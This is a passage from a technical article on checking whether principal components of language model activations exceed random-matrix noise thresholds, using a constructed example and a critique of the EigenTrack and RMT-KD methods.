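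Economists call this problem spurious factors. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that when many unrelated series wander without returning to a fixed level, a few components absorb nearly all the variation. Standard criteria for choosing the number of factors then select a few, although the series share none. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) covers the case where only some of the series wander. With 100 unrelated series and 100 observations, the first three components still explain 38% of the variance, compared with at most about 12% for independent noise of the same size. Longer series make the problem worse.

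Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, find similar factors even when each series returns to its average, if it does so very slowly. The effect depends on how long the correlation lasts compared with the length of the data. A correlation of 0.8 between successive tokens has almost vanished after 20 tokens, so it would not produce these curves in a text of 1,000 tokens, but a topic that drifts over the whole text could.

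Onatski and Wang recommend always comparing PCA of the original data with PCA of the differences between successive observations. For a random walk, the differences are the independent steps, and the large components disappear. But differencing activations can also remove real structure. For example, a direction that encodes a document's language is constant within the document, so it vanishes when we subtract the activations of neighbouring tokens.

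Smooth signals cause similar trouble in neuroscience. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Maxwell Shinn on "phantom oscillations", wave-shaped components that PCA finds in smooth or time-shifted recordings that contain no oscillation. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example in which every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal z(t) but neuron i has a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is approximately

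aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where aᵢ is the neuron's strength and z′ is the slope of the signal. PCA therefore finds a second component shaped like the slope, and larger shifts add more components. One signal then looks like several. The same could happen in a network if some coordinates respond to a word a few tokens later than others.

### Outliers from a few extreme vectors

Even independent samples can produce a misleading outlier if a few of them are extreme. In 4,096 dimensions, the lengths of Gaussian vectors vary by only about 1%. Suppose one vector in the sample is r times as long as the others. Its effect follows from the BBP formulas with the roles of d and n exchanged. The vector acts as a spike of strength r² − 1 among the samples, and it produces an outlier eigenvalue if

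r² − 1 > √(n/d).

With four vectors per dimension and equal background variance, a single vector only 1.73 times the usual length is enough to push an eigenvalue above the bulk. The required ratio rises to 3.3 with 100 vectors per dimension and to about ten with 10,000. Massive activations far exceed these ratios, but unlike the direction of a single outlier, their direction recurs in every sample.

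A single extreme coordinate can have the same effect. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, an entry larger than about (nd)^(1/4) produces an outlier. For d = 4,096 and n = 16,384, this threshold is about 90 standard deviations. The theorems require a finite fourth moment because it ensures that the largest of the nd entries eventually stays below the threshold as the matrix grows.

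In smaller samples, a finite fourth moment does not always prevent noise from creating outlying singular values. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, Jha (2026) simulated 2,000 samples of 200 variables, then shuffled each variable separately to destroy any shared structure. The shuffled data had larger leading singular values with noise from Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails but a finite fourth moment, than with Gaussian noise. At this size, an entry must exceed about 25 standard deviations to create an outlier, and roughly one in five of these t-distributed data sets contains such an entry. Jha replaces each value with its rank within its variable, so that no entry can be extreme. But ranking also changes the covariance matrix, so the resulting directions are not those of the original activations.

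We can easily spot an outlier of this kind by squaring the samples' projections onto the component and finding what share of the total comes from the largest few. In the example with four vectors per dimension, a vector three times the usual length produces an eigenvalue of 3.4, well above the bulk edge of 2.25, and accounts for 62% of the variance along its component. For a Gaussian component with 16,384 samples, the largest share from any one sample would be about 0.1%. We can then remove the extreme vectors and repeat the PCA to see whether the component depends on them.

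A rare concept can also put most of a component's variance in a few samples, so researchers should read the texts behind the extreme vectors before discarding them. If the vectors come from many independent documents on the same subject, the direction may be real, and a larger sample of texts on that subject would test it. If they come from one document or one malformed input, the sample contains only one instance of the pattern, even if the eigenvalue is large.

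## Checks to run on a set of principal directions

Real activations violate several of the BBP theorem's assumptions, so testing a set of principal directions takes more than one check. The order of the checks matters because an extreme token left in the data distorts the estimate of the background variance, which shifts the calculated bulk edge.

### Choosing and preparing the samples

The sampling unit is whatever a researcher would collect anew to repeat the study. For activations on ordinary text, this is usually the document rather than the token. The researcher can then average each document's tokens into one vector, or take several tokens from each document, spaced far enough apart that neighbouring samples have little correlation.

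Averaging activations over each document works well for finding directions that represent topics or personas, but individual tokens work better for parts of speech. With 800 documents of 50 tokens each, d = 4,096, and a background that varies independently from token to token, averaging divides both n and the background variance by 50. If a direction's strength is constant within each document, this lowers the threshold for its original θ from 0.32 to 0.045. If the strength varies independently from token to token, averaging also divides the signal variance by 50, and the threshold rises to 2.26.

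The next step is to centre the data. Otherwise, the average activation can appear as a large component whose direction will be almost identical in any two halves of the data. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* distinguishes centring across samples from subtracting each vector's own average over its coordinates, which generally gives a different dimensionality.

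The analyst also has to decide how to handle massive activations. Besides the earlier remedies of dropping extreme tokens or subtracting the dominant component, one option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This controls extreme coordinates, but PCA then returns the principal directions of the correlation matrix, which differ from those of the original activations. Whichever remedy is used, PCA is worth running both with and without the extreme values.

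### Estimating the background variance

The bulk edge is proportional to σ², so overestimating σ² by 10% raises the edge by 10%. The simplest estimate of σ² is the mean of all the sample eigenvalues, which includes the variance of the true directions. This hardly matters when there are a few true directions of moderate variance, but it makes the mean useless when one component holds 97% of the variance.

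The noise variance σ² can be estimated from the median eigenvalue, which one huge eigenvalue barely changes. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, estimate the noise level from the median singular value, which is the square root of the median eigenvalue up to a scale factor. The median needs a correction because the Marchenko–Pastur law is skewed. For σ² = 1, the law's median is about 0.97 when c = 0.1 and 0.65 when c = 1, so using the raw median as σ² at c = 1 would set the edge about 35% too low.

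A fitted estimate uses more of the spectrum. In *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, Ke, Ma and Lin (2020) discard the top and bottom 20% of the nonzero eigenvalues. They plot the rest against the values that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for σ² = 1 and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is the estimate of σ². In a simulation with d = 500, n = 1,000 and ten true directions, the fit gave 2.04 for a true σ² of 2, while the mean eigenvalue would give about 2.07. The fit puts the edge at 5.94 and the mean puts it at 6.03, compared with a correct value of 5.83. All three values are well below the predicted outliers at about 7.

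The plot also tests the model's assumption that the background variances are equal. If the points curve away from the line, the variances are unequal and no single σ² will give the right edge. Ke and colleagues extend the model by letting the background variances follow a gamma distribution, with one extra parameter for their spread.

Another warning sign is that the mean and the corrected median give different estimates of σ². In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 1/j, 349 directions pass the ordinary threshold when σ² is the mean, and more than 1,500 pass when it is the median population eigenvalue.

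Even two fitted estimates can give different counts of components above the noise. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compared the method of Ke and colleagues with one that smooths the histogram of singular values and fits the Marchenko–Pastur density to it. They tested both on the weights of small image classifiers, not on activations. For one layer with 1,024 singular values, the two methods gave counts of 226 and 260. The counts differed most for networks trained on the harder of two image sets, where the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted less well.

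### Comparing eigenvalues with the edge

In pure noise, the top eigenvalue lands above the limiting edge in about 17% of samples. Ke and colleagues therefore add a margin based on the Tracy–Widom distribution and count only the eigenvalues above

σ²[(1 + √c)² + t n^(−2/3) c^(−1/6) (1 + √c)^(4/3)].

The number t sets the false positive rate. A t of 0.45 gives a rate of 10%, which Ke and colleagues recommend for most settings, and a t of 2.02 gives a rate of 1%. If the tokens are correlated, n should be the effective sample size.

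For d = 4,096 and n = 40,000, the edge is 1.742σ² and the 1% margin adds 0.004σ². A 1% error in σ² would move the edge by 0.017σ², so at this size the margin matters much less than the accuracy of the σ² estimate.

Dobriban and Owen (2019), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, leave the Tracy–Widom margin out of their algorithms because it is so small. They suggest that users who want to avoid false positives could require a singular value 5% above the edge, or about 10% for eigenvalues. They doubt that anything closer to the noise is worth interpreting. This stricter threshold is based on usefulness and would exclude some real directions.

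### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis builds a noise-only comparison from the data. Horn introduced it in 1965 with simulated data, and in 1992 Buja and Eyuboglu published a version that shuffles the real data. For activations, this version starts with a table that has a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. It shuffles each column separately, then runs PCA on the shuffled table.

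After 19 such shuffles, the first component passes if its eigenvalue exceeds the top eigenvalue of every shuffled table, which happens by chance one time in 20. The procedure then compares the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues of the shuffled tables and continues until a component fails.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains that shuffling works because it leaves independent noise statistically unchanged but breaks up a direction that many coordinates share. The paper proves that the method finds the large components in certain high-dimensional models but misses smaller ones.

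The shuffling in parallel analysis preserves each coordinate's variance and extreme values but removes all relationships between coordinates. This is a problem if the background coordinates are themselves correlated. Suppose the directions of the earlier two-level background (variances of 1.9 and 0.1) are unrelated to the coordinate axes. Every coordinate then has a variance close to 1, so when c = 0.25 the shuffled tables have an edge of 2.25, although the real background extends to 3.49. With a power-law background, parallel analysis would report very many components, because it tests whether the coordinates are correlated at all.

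Shuffling also destroys relationships between tokens. It scatters the entries of an unusually long vector over many rows, so the shuffled tables contain no long vectors, and an outlier caused by a long vector will pass the test.

*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) proposes randomly reversing the sign of each entry instead. Every entry stays in its row, so long vectors stay long and produce similar outliers in the comparison tables. A researcher could extend this to documents by giving all of a document's tokens the same random sign in a given coordinate. Any offset the tokens share would keep its size, so the comparison tables would contain outliers like those from single documents in the real data.

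Heavy-tailed noise and components of mixed strength cause further errors. Jha simulated 2,000 samples of 400 variables with 12 true components. Ordinary parallel analysis always found the right number when the components were equally strong and the noise was Gaussian. It never found the right number when the noise had heavy tails and the components were weak, or when the components were a mix of strong and weak instead of equal. Rank-based parallel analysis was right every time in the corresponding PCA simulations. Jha also reports that sign-flipping was right at most 6% of the time, even in easy cases. That is hard to reconcile with the simulations in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, where the method correctly identified two strong components unless one was more than four times stronger than the other.

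### Shadowing and deflation

Shuffling can fail when components differ in strength, a problem known as shadowing. Shuffling breaks up a strong component but keeps its variance, which then counts as noise. If the component is spread evenly over all coordinates, its extra variance θ multiplies the shuffled edge by 1 + θ/d. A component with 97% of the variance would multiply the edge by about 33 and hide almost everything else.

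If the component lies along a single coordinate, shuffling preserves that coordinate's variance, so the shuffled tables have a top eigenvalue as large as the real table's. Even the dominant component may then fail the shuffling test.

Dobriban and Owen replace the random shuffles with a calculation. They use the variance of each coordinate as a background variance λⱼ in the curve ψ(α) for unequal backgrounds. The curve's minimum over values of α above the largest λⱼ is the edge that shuffling would approximate. Their method gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster than 20 shuffles, but it is still subject to shadowing.

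The proposed remedy for shadowing is deflation, which subtracts the top component from the data if it passes, recalculates the edge and tests the next component. Deflation can fail badly once it removes a noise component, because this lowers the remaining variance and therefore the edge, so the next noise component passes too.

Dobriban and Owen saw this in genetic data from 1,043 people in 51 populations, with 9,730 genetic markers:

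| Method | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Shuffling | 212 |
| Calculated edge | 122 |
| Calculated edge with deflation | 1,042 |
| Deflation with a stricter cut-off | 4 |

Deflation alone kept every available component. Dobriban and Owen attribute this to the clustering of people into regions and countries, which violates the assumption that samples are independent. Tokens are similarly clustered into documents, so the same failure could occur with activations. The first eight components showed visible clusters of people, so the strictest method probably missed some structure.

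### Detecting a component and reconstructing the data

The stricter cut-off instead tests whether keeping a component makes a reconstruction of the noise-free data more accurate. The reconstruction uses both the direction and each token's score along it, and noise affects both.

Set σ² = 1 and divide the data table by √n. The true component then has squared size θ (the sum of its squared entries), and the estimated one has squared size λ. Let a be the alignment of the direction, and let a′ = (θ² − c)/(θ² + θ) be the corresponding squared cosine for the scores. Keeping the component gives a squared error of

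λ + θ − 2√(λθaa′),

while dropping it gives an error of θ. Keeping it helps only if λ < 4θaa′. Dobriban and Owen use this inequality for their strict cut-off, and for uniform noise it leads to Gavish and Donoho's formula. Gavish and Donoho state the cut-off for singular values. The table converts it to eigenvalues.

| c = d/n | Bulk edge | Reconstruction cut-off | θ needed for detection | θ needed for reconstruction | Alignment at the cut-off |
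|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 0.32 | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.09 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 3.91 | 0.71 | 2.19 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

At c = 1, a true direction must be three times as strong to improve a reconstruction as it must be to produce an outlier. Gavish and Donoho prove that, in the limit, no other fixed cut-off gives a smaller reconstruction error, whatever the true components are. Their cut-off also does at least as well as keeping exactly the true number of components, and for square matrices its worst-case error is three-fifths of that method's.

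The cut-off is too strict if the only question is whether a direction exists. At c = 0.25, a component with θ = 1 falls below the cut-off even though its alignment is 0.60. Its direction is informative, but adding it to a reconstruction would increase the error.

### Splitting the documents into two halves

The most direct check is to repeat the analysis on new data, and a split imitates this. Assign half the documents to each group, then centre and run PCA on each group separately. Let x and y be the two top directions, with signs chosen so that both point towards the true direction v. If each has alignment a with v, then

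x = √a v + √(1 − a) r and y = √a v + √(1 − a) s,

where r and s are unit vectors orthogonal to v. Multiplying these out gives

x · y = a + (1 − a) r · s.

In the spiked model, the errors r and s are independent and equally likely to point in any direction orthogonal to v. Their dot product averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. The absolute cosine between x and y therefore estimates a, the squared cosine of each with v. Maillard and Goldt use this result in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) to check whether two independently fitted models have found the same leading direction.

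If two extractions of a direction have independent errors of similar size, the cosine between them estimates each one's squared cosine with the true direction, and squaring it understates the alignment. Yoo and colleagues extracted the assistant direction twice, and the squared cosines between the extractions were 0.94 in English and 0.78 in Swahili. Under the same assumptions about the errors, each extraction's squared cosine with the true direction was about 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili.

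The overlap is between directions estimated from half the data, and estimates from the full sample are more accurate. For a strong direction, doubling the sample size n raises the alignment from a to about 2a/(1 + a), so a split-half cosine of 0.8 implies a full-sample alignment of about 0.89. Near the threshold, the improvement is larger than this formula gives.

Components can change order between halves, so a researcher should compare each direction in one half with several in the other. When eigenvalues are close, the researcher should instead compare the spans of the first k directions in each half, using the singular values of the k × k table of cosines between the two sets. Rotating the directions within either span does not change these values. In the spiked model with equally strong directions, their average estimates a. For two unrelated spans, the average squared singular value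 would be k/d, which is 0.024 for k = 100 and d = 4,096.

With a power-law background, the errors fall mostly on a few neighbouring directions. The cosine is still correct on average if the errors are small, but it varies more. For a direction in the middle of a 1/j spectrum with an alignment of 0.9, the random part of the cosine is typically about 0.045 in size, compared with 0.002 in the spiked model.

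High overlap is also weaker evidence than it seems when the spectrum is steep. Maillard and Goldt split a collection of celebrity photographs into separate subsets and found that the top directions agreed strongly even with few images. They then randomised the phases of each image's Fourier coefficients (the strengths of its wave patterns), which kept the power-law spectrum but removed the correlations between the coefficients. The overlap did not change, so the agreement came from the spectrum rather than those correlations.

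Maillard and Goldt recover a sharp transition by rescaling the Fourier coefficients to equal variance before computing the directions. Their test requires a suitable basis, which images have. They leave open the extension to transformers that generate text.

### Plotting alignment against sample size

A researcher cannot tell from a single overlap whether more data would help. They can repeat the split with 100, 200 and 400 documents per half and compare the resulting curve with the alignment formula, using the θ estimated from the full sample. For a true direction, the overlap should stay near zero until n passes d/θ² and then rise towards 1, while for a noise direction it should stay near zero throughout.

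*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* describes a similar practice for dimensionality, in which researchers plot the estimate against subsample size and judge by eye whether it has levelled off. Comparing the curve with a formula is a stricter test, because the formula also predicts where the rise should begin. The subsamples need to be made up of whole documents, because with random tokens a pattern from one document can follow the predicted curve as closely as a real direction would.

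### A constructed example

This example uses constructed data, and all the numbers come from the limiting formulas. A researcher takes the first token and 50 widely spaced later tokens from each of 800 documents, with d = 4,096. Apart from the components below, the background has variance 1 in every direction and is independent across tokens.

The first-position vectors are so extreme that, when they are included, the top component holds 97% of the variance. The mean eigenvalue is then 33, which would put the edge at about 58, but the corrected median is still 1.00. Removing the first-position tokens leaves 40,000 tokens, and the mean and corrected median then agree to within 0.2%. With c = 0.1024 and √c = 0.32, the edge is (1 + 0.32)² = 1.742. The 1% Tracy–Widom margin raises it to 1.746.

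Three candidate components remain:

- The noun component reflects how noun-like each token is. It varies independently from token to token and has θ = 3.
- The one-document component comes from a single document full of repeated boilerplate. All 50 of its vectors share an offset of length 40, compared with a typical vector length of 64. This makes them only 18% longer than usual, so a filter for extreme lengths would miss them. The offset adds 40²/800 = 2 to the variance along its direction.
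- The weak component also varies independently from token to token, with θ = 0.6.

| Check | Noun component | One-document component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample eigenvalue | 4.14 | 3.15 | 1.87 |
| Above 1.746 (edge plus margin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passes parallel analysis with shuffled columns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 2.51 (reconstruction cut-off) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosine between halves, tokens split at random | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
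| Cosine between halves, documents split | 0.91 | About 0.01 | 0.32 |

The one-document component passes every test that treats tokens as independent. A random split puts about 25 of the document's tokens in each half, so both halves contain the same offset. Splitting by document instead puts all of them in one half, where the offset's strength doubles and its eigenvalue rises to 5.26, above the noun component's 4.27. A researcher who compared only the first component of each half would find almost no agreement and might wrongly reject the noun component.

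Two other checks would reveal the document's influence. Measuring each document's share of the sum of squared projections onto the component would show that this one supplies about 65%, although it contains only 0.125% of the tokens. Flipping signs by document would reproduce the offset in the comparison tables, giving them a top eigenvalue near 3.15.

The last step is to repeat the splits at smaller sizes. The cosines between halves would be:

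| Tokens per half | Noun | Weak | One-document, split by document | One-document, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.75 |
| 20,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | Near 0 | 0.86 |

The researcher can accept the noun component as a reproducible and well-estimated direction, with an alignment of 0.96 in the full sample. The researcher should reject the one-document component because it is not a general feature of the texts.

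The weak component is real but poorly estimated. Solving the eigenvalue formula with an eigenvalue of 1.87 gives θ = 0.6. At that strength, the overlap should begin to rise at about 11,400 tokens per half, and it does. The direction's full-sample alignment is 0.61, so 39% of its squared length is noise. Reaching an alignment of 0.9 would take about 175,000 tokens, or 3,500 documents at 50 tokens each. Dobriban and Owen's suggested 5% margin on singular values would put the eigenvalue cut-off at 1.92 and discard this component.

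The component from the first-position tokens would have passed the document split with a cosine of almost exactly 1, because every document has a first token. Only the check for extreme tokens at the start removed it.

### What each check detects and misses

Components can also pass these checks and still give a misleading plot of the data. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) examined nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth. Two components explained about 94% of the variance and exceeded Gavish and Donoho's cut-off. Their scatter plot suggested a cluster, but Marchetti uses other methods to argue that the data form a ring.

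The evidence for the ring is not strong, because it depends on comparing only the angles between data points, and any nearly two-dimensional cloud lies close to a circle if we ignore length. Still, we cannot tell by counting components whether the data form a ring or a cluster.

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing results with and without extreme values | Components from massive activations or single long vectors | Artefacts made of ordinary-sized values |
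| Comparing estimates of σ² | A dominant component or an uneven background | Dependence between tokens |
| Marchenko–Pastur edge with a Tracy–Widom margin | Eigenvalues too large for independent noise of equal variance | Whether the cause is a true direction, dependent tokens, an uneven background or an extreme vector |
| Parallel analysis with shuffled columns | Correlation between coordinates | Small components in the shadow of large ones, and whether a few documents caused the correlation |
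| Sign-flipping by document | Outliers no larger than single documents could produce | Small components in the shadow of large ones |
| Gavish–Donoho cut-off | Components that improve a reconstruction | Weaker directions that are still informative |
| Random split of tokens | Directions that depend on a few tokens | Patterns that belong to one document |
| Split by document | Directions that new documents would not reproduce | Reproducible artefacts, such as those from first tokens, token position or a shared prompt template |
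| Alignment against n, by document | Whether more documents would improve the estimate | Reproducible artefacts, whose alignment also rises with n |

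## How the threshold has been used on language model activations

Several recent papers use the BBP threshold to interpret language model activations. Two of them introduce working systems, EigenTrack for detecting false answers and RMT-KD for shrinking networks. Both do well on their own benchmarks, but neither result depends on whether activations follow the BBP theorem.

### EigenTrack

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, try to detect hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) while a model is still writing. Their program repeats four steps as the model generates text:

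1. Take the newest token's activation vectors from several layers and join them end to end into one long vector.
2. Stack the long vectors for the last N tokens, a sliding window, and compute the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix.
3. Reduce the eigenvalues to 22 features. These include the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between neighbouring ones, the entropy (how evenly the variance is spread) and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law.
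4. Feed the features to a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs the probability that the answer is a hallucination.

Ettori and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen factual one. Guessing gives 0.5. On LLaMa-7B, EigenTrack reached 0.894, compared with 0.871 for the best of four other methods. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models.

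The hallucinated answers came from giving each model a passage with an unrelated question, and the factual answers came from passages with their own questions. A larger model checked the labels. The prompts therefore differ between the two classes, so the classifier could be detecting the mismatch between passage and question rather than whether the answer is true.

In a second task, EigenTrack was tested on distinguishing questions about European law from everyday web questions. It scored 0.924 on LLaMa-7B, compared with 0.921 for ODIN, a standard method. EigenTrack was trained on labelled examples of both kinds, whereas ODIN used no labelled legal questions.

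### Thirty tokens in 32,768 dimensions

The windows contain very few tokens relative to the number of dimensions. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) reports a 30-token window for its main results. According to a second thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), the program typically reads one layer in every three or four. LLaMa-7B has 32 layers of width 4,096, so reading every fourth layer gives vectors of length 32,768. With a 30-token window, the ratio of dimensions to tokens is c ≈ 1,092.

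At that ratio, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that all but 30 of the eigenvalues are zero and that those 30 lie between 1,027σ² and 1,159σ², within about 6% of their average. The 30 vectors would then have nearly equal lengths and be nearly orthogonal to one another, unlike those of successive tokens in a coherent text. If every pair of tokens had a cosine of 0.1, the top eigenvalue would be 3.9 times the average, far beyond the bulk edge at 1.06 times. An outlier in such a window may therefore mean only that neighbouring tokens resemble each other. The paper's covariance formula also does not subtract the mean, so any average activation the tokens share adds to the first component.

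Even if the noise model were right, an outlier would give little information about a direction. The threshold is θ ≈ 33, and a direction twice that strong would have an alignment of only 0.04. An alignment of 0.5 would require θ ≈ 1,094. EigenTrack avoids this problem because it uses only the eigenvalues.

### The layer normalisation argument

Ettori and colleagues argue that the Marchenko–Pastur law should hold because layer normalisation centres the activations and equalises their variance, and training with weight decay and Adam-style optimisers keeps the coordinates weakly correlated. They add that the layers are wide enough for large-matrix results to apply.

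The first step is wrong because variance across a token's coordinates is different from variance across tokens. Layer normalisation takes each token separately, subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. This fixes the length of each vector, but the Marchenko–Pastur law needs the coordinates to vary independently, and with equal variance, from one token to the next. For example, suppose every token's vector is either v or −v, where half of v's coordinates are +1 and half are −1. Layer normalisation leaves these vectors unchanged, and a single direction carries all the variance.

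The models also differ from the argument's description. LLaMa, Qwen and Mistral use a variant of layer normalization called RMSNorm, which rescales each vector without subtracting its average. They apply it to the copy of the residual stream that each block reads, so the stream itself can still contain massive activations.

The step about weak correlation also has little support. Ettori and colleagues cite *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* for it, but low-rank layers confine their outputs to fewer directions, which would tend to make coordinates more correlated.

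Measurements on the same model families contradict that conclusion. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes drawing random directions from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as a model's activations. If the variances were equal across 4,096 dimensions, 95% of the cosines between these directions would be below about 0.03. The measured 95th percentile was 0.90 for a Llama model and 0.995 for a Qwen model, so most of the random directions were close to a single axis. For OLMo-3 it was 0.26. The paper attributes the concentration to massive activations.

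### What EigenTrack's accuracy shows

The recurrent network learns from labelled examples, so it can use any difference between the two classes. An AUROC of 0.894 shows that the eigenvalues of factual and hallucinated answers differ in this test, but not that either set resembles noise.

The distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law was among the most useful features, but the distance from another fixed curve might work as well. One could test this directly by replacing the law with an arbitrary reference spectrum and checking whether accuracy falls. Ettori and colleagues instead compared sets of three features. On LLaMa-7B, the best set scored 0.789 and the worst 0.698, so even the least useful features carried some information.

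Their measurements also fit their hypothesis poorly. They expected hallucinated text to lose structure and become more like noise, while factual text kept the stronger outliers. On LLaMa-3B, hallucinated text was closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law and had higher entropy, as expected. But its leading eigenvalues were larger than those of factual text, which the paper describes as variance concentrating in a few directions. The activations may have been larger overall for hallucinated text, since the median eigenvalue was also higher. Dividing the leading eigenvalues by the total variance would test this.

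### Two wrong versions of the threshold

*EigenTrack* defines θ as the extra variance along a true direction, so the population covariance for a single direction is σ²I + θvvᵀ, and the BBP condition is θ > σ²√c. The paper instead gives θ > σ²(1 + √c) and calls this equivalent to a population eigenvalue above the bulk edge, σ²(1 + √c)². These two conditions are not equivalent, and both are too strict. The table converts the conditions to values of θ for σ² = 1.

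| c = d/n | Correct threshold | First stated condition | Second stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,092 | 33 | 34 | 1,158 |

The first error in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* comes from using θ for two different quantities. Ettori correctly derives a critical value of 1 + √c from the correct formula for the outlier's position, in which θ is the whole population eigenvalue. The thesis then applies this value to the spiked model, where θ is only the extra variance. A later chapter makes a different mistake by comparing *sample* eigenvalues with σ²(1 + √c), which would count a great deal of noise as signal.

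Neither system uses these formulas. EigenTrack measures distances from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and RMT-KD cuts at the bulk edge, which its paper states correctly. The misstated threshold could still mislead a reader who uses it to plan a study. For θ = 1.5, the first condition would require four vectors per dimension, when 0.44 is enough to cross the real threshold. For θ = 1 or less, it would imply that no amount of data could reveal the direction.

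### RMT-KD

In *RMT-KD*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) use the bulk edge to decide how far to shrink a network. They train the network to a set accuracy, run a tenth of the training data through it, compute the covariance of one layer's activations, and fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to its eigenvalues. They then add a fixed linear layer that projects the activations onto the principal directions whose eigenvalues exceed the fitted edge, and narrow the later layers to match.

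The smaller network then trains again on the correct labels and, through distillation, on the outputs of the network before the cut. The procedure repeats layer by layer until the network is small enough or its accuracy drops too far.

| Network | Reduction in parameters | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, average of three language tasks | 80.9% | +1.8% |
| BERT-tiny, same tasks | 58.8% | +1.4% |
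| ResNet-50, image classification | 47.7% | +0.7% |

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a reduction of 42.7% and a gain of 0.2% in the same comparison. The paper is inconsistent about its main result, because the abstract reports a 2% accuracy loss at 80% reduction. Ettori and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so the gains are not improvements on the usual pretrained BERT.

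RMT-KD always keeps the leading principal directions, so it is ordinary PCA with random matrix theory used only to choose the number of components.

The number of directions RMT-KD keeps also depends on an adjustable setting. The fit needs a starting value for σ², which Ettori and colleagues take from a chosen quantile of the eigenvalues. A higher quantile raises the edge and removes more directions. They found the best balance between model size and accuracy at quantiles of 40% to 50%. If the eigenvalues had a clear Marchenko–Pastur bulk, the fit should reach nearly the same σ² from any reasonable starting value, so its sensitivity to the quantile suggests that the bulk is poorly defined. Choosing the quantile by its effect on accuracy is also much like choosing a percentage of explained variance, the kind of heuristic that RMT-KD aims to replace.

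The sample sizes also make it doubtful that the discarded directions are noise. BERT-base has d = 768, and a tenth of the SST-2 sentiment data is about 6,700 sentences. With one vector per sentence, c is about 0.11 and the edge is at 1.8σ². With ten tokens per sentence, each counted as a sample, the edge falls to about 1.2σ². Sampling error is then small compared with the real differences in variance between directions, so many of the eigenvalues below the edge probably belong to real directions with modest variance.

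Retraining obscures how much the discarded directions mattered, because the later layers can learn to do the task with whatever remains after each projection. Good final accuracy therefore shows that a narrower network can learn the task, but the original network might still have used information in the discarded directions. Measuring accuracy before retraining would be a useful control, as would retraining after a random projection to the same number of dimensions. Ettori and colleagues compare RMT-KD only with other compression methods.

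The difference could be large. Li and colleagues kept only the leading directions of OLMo-2-7B's last layer, without retraining, and the model's accuracy collapsed. Their cut was probably much harsher than RMT-KD's, but it measured what the existing network was using.

### Weight matrices have a real random starting point

The Marchenko–Pastur law is better justified for a network's weights than for its activations. Before training, the entries of a weight matrix are independent random numbers, so its squared singular values follow the law, and any later departures from it are effects of training. Activations don't follow the law even before training, because an untrained network passes on the uneven spectrum of its input data.

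*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur range. To test whether departures from that range are related to activations, it also compares each singular vector of a weight matrix with the principal directions of the activations entering that matrix. In one BERT matrix with 768 input dimensions, singular vectors whose singular values fell outside the range had a cosine above 0.5 with their best-matching principal direction, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance. The match was much weaker for singular values inside the range.

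Some of the informative singular values were unusually small. Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from Pythia's weight matrices. In two types of matrix, removing the smallest tenth hurt the model's predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle. These small values lie below the lower edge of the law, so they are outliers too. A rule that keeps only values above the upper edge, as RMT-KD does for activations, would discard them.

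The effect of removing singular values also depends on when they are removed. For BERT on a yes-or-no question task, removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on final accuracy, but removing them afterwards sharply reduced it. This supports the concern about retraining, since a network can learn to work without components that it would otherwise come to depend on.

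A network can depend on components that are still random. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy on ten classes. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers, accuracy fell to chance. The same removal lowered the accuracy of a fully trained version only from 53.5% to 50%. The later layers of the partly frozen network had been trained on a random transformation of the image, so they depended on that transformation staying intact.

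### The August 2026 attention study

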